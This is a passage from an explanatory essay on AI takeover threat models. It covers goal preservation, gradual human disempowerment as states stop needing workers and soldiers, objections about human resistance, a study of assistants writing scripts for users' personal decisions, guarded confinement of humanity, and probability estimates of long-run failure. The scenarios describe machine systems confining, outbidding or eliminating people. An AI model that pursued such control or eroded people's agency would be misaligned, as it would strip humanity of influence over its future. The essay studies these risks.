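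These are theorems about idealised agents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that several common learning methods produce agents that don't meet the conditions for preserving their goals, so Menezes could be right about some designs. If a system does preserve its goals, that helps people only if the goals are good enough, because complete indifference to humans would last just as slight concern for them would.

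### Surviving without control

People could survive indefinitely and still have no say over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without an attack or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little by ignoring its citizens. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

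Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, a government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. A company or country that kept humans in charge might fall behind those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, which could end in extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop supplying what they need.

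Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. Fear of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before any superintelligence exists, much as fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance works best while strikes and protests can still do damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest. An upheaval could also make the transition more violent.

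Some early evidence suggests that people are handing decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found cases where the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the reason is unclear. The study covers only individuals, and people who rely on an assistant in their personal lives can still vote against their government.

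Separation would at best be a form of relative disempowerment, in which people might run their own affairs on Earth while machines controlled nearly everything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Guarded confinement could meet both conditions, because the guards would be there to stop people from building the one thing that might restore their influence. Some people would find such a life acceptable if they were healthy, prosperous and mostly left alone, but others would see it as the loss of humanity's future.

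### When is the end state the greater danger?

The transition is more dangerous than what follows if the mature system has stable goals, no serious rivals and at least slight concern for people. Its main reasons to harm them would then be scarcity and fear, which would fade as it grew. But for people to stay safe, the chance of a breakdown would have to start low and keep falling. If each of the four conditions began with a 0.1% yearly chance of failing, and that chance halved every century, there would be a 55% chance that at least one eventually failed. Starting at 0.01% would reduce this to 8%.

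The end state is more dangerous than the transition if the system is completely indifferent to people and always seeks more resources. Surviving the transition would then only delay the loss of Earth, unless taking the planet used more resources than it yielded. The end state could also be worse if the transition was peaceful only because machines still needed human workers. People's incomes might rise for decades, but that would be poor evidence of how the machines would treat people they no longer needed.
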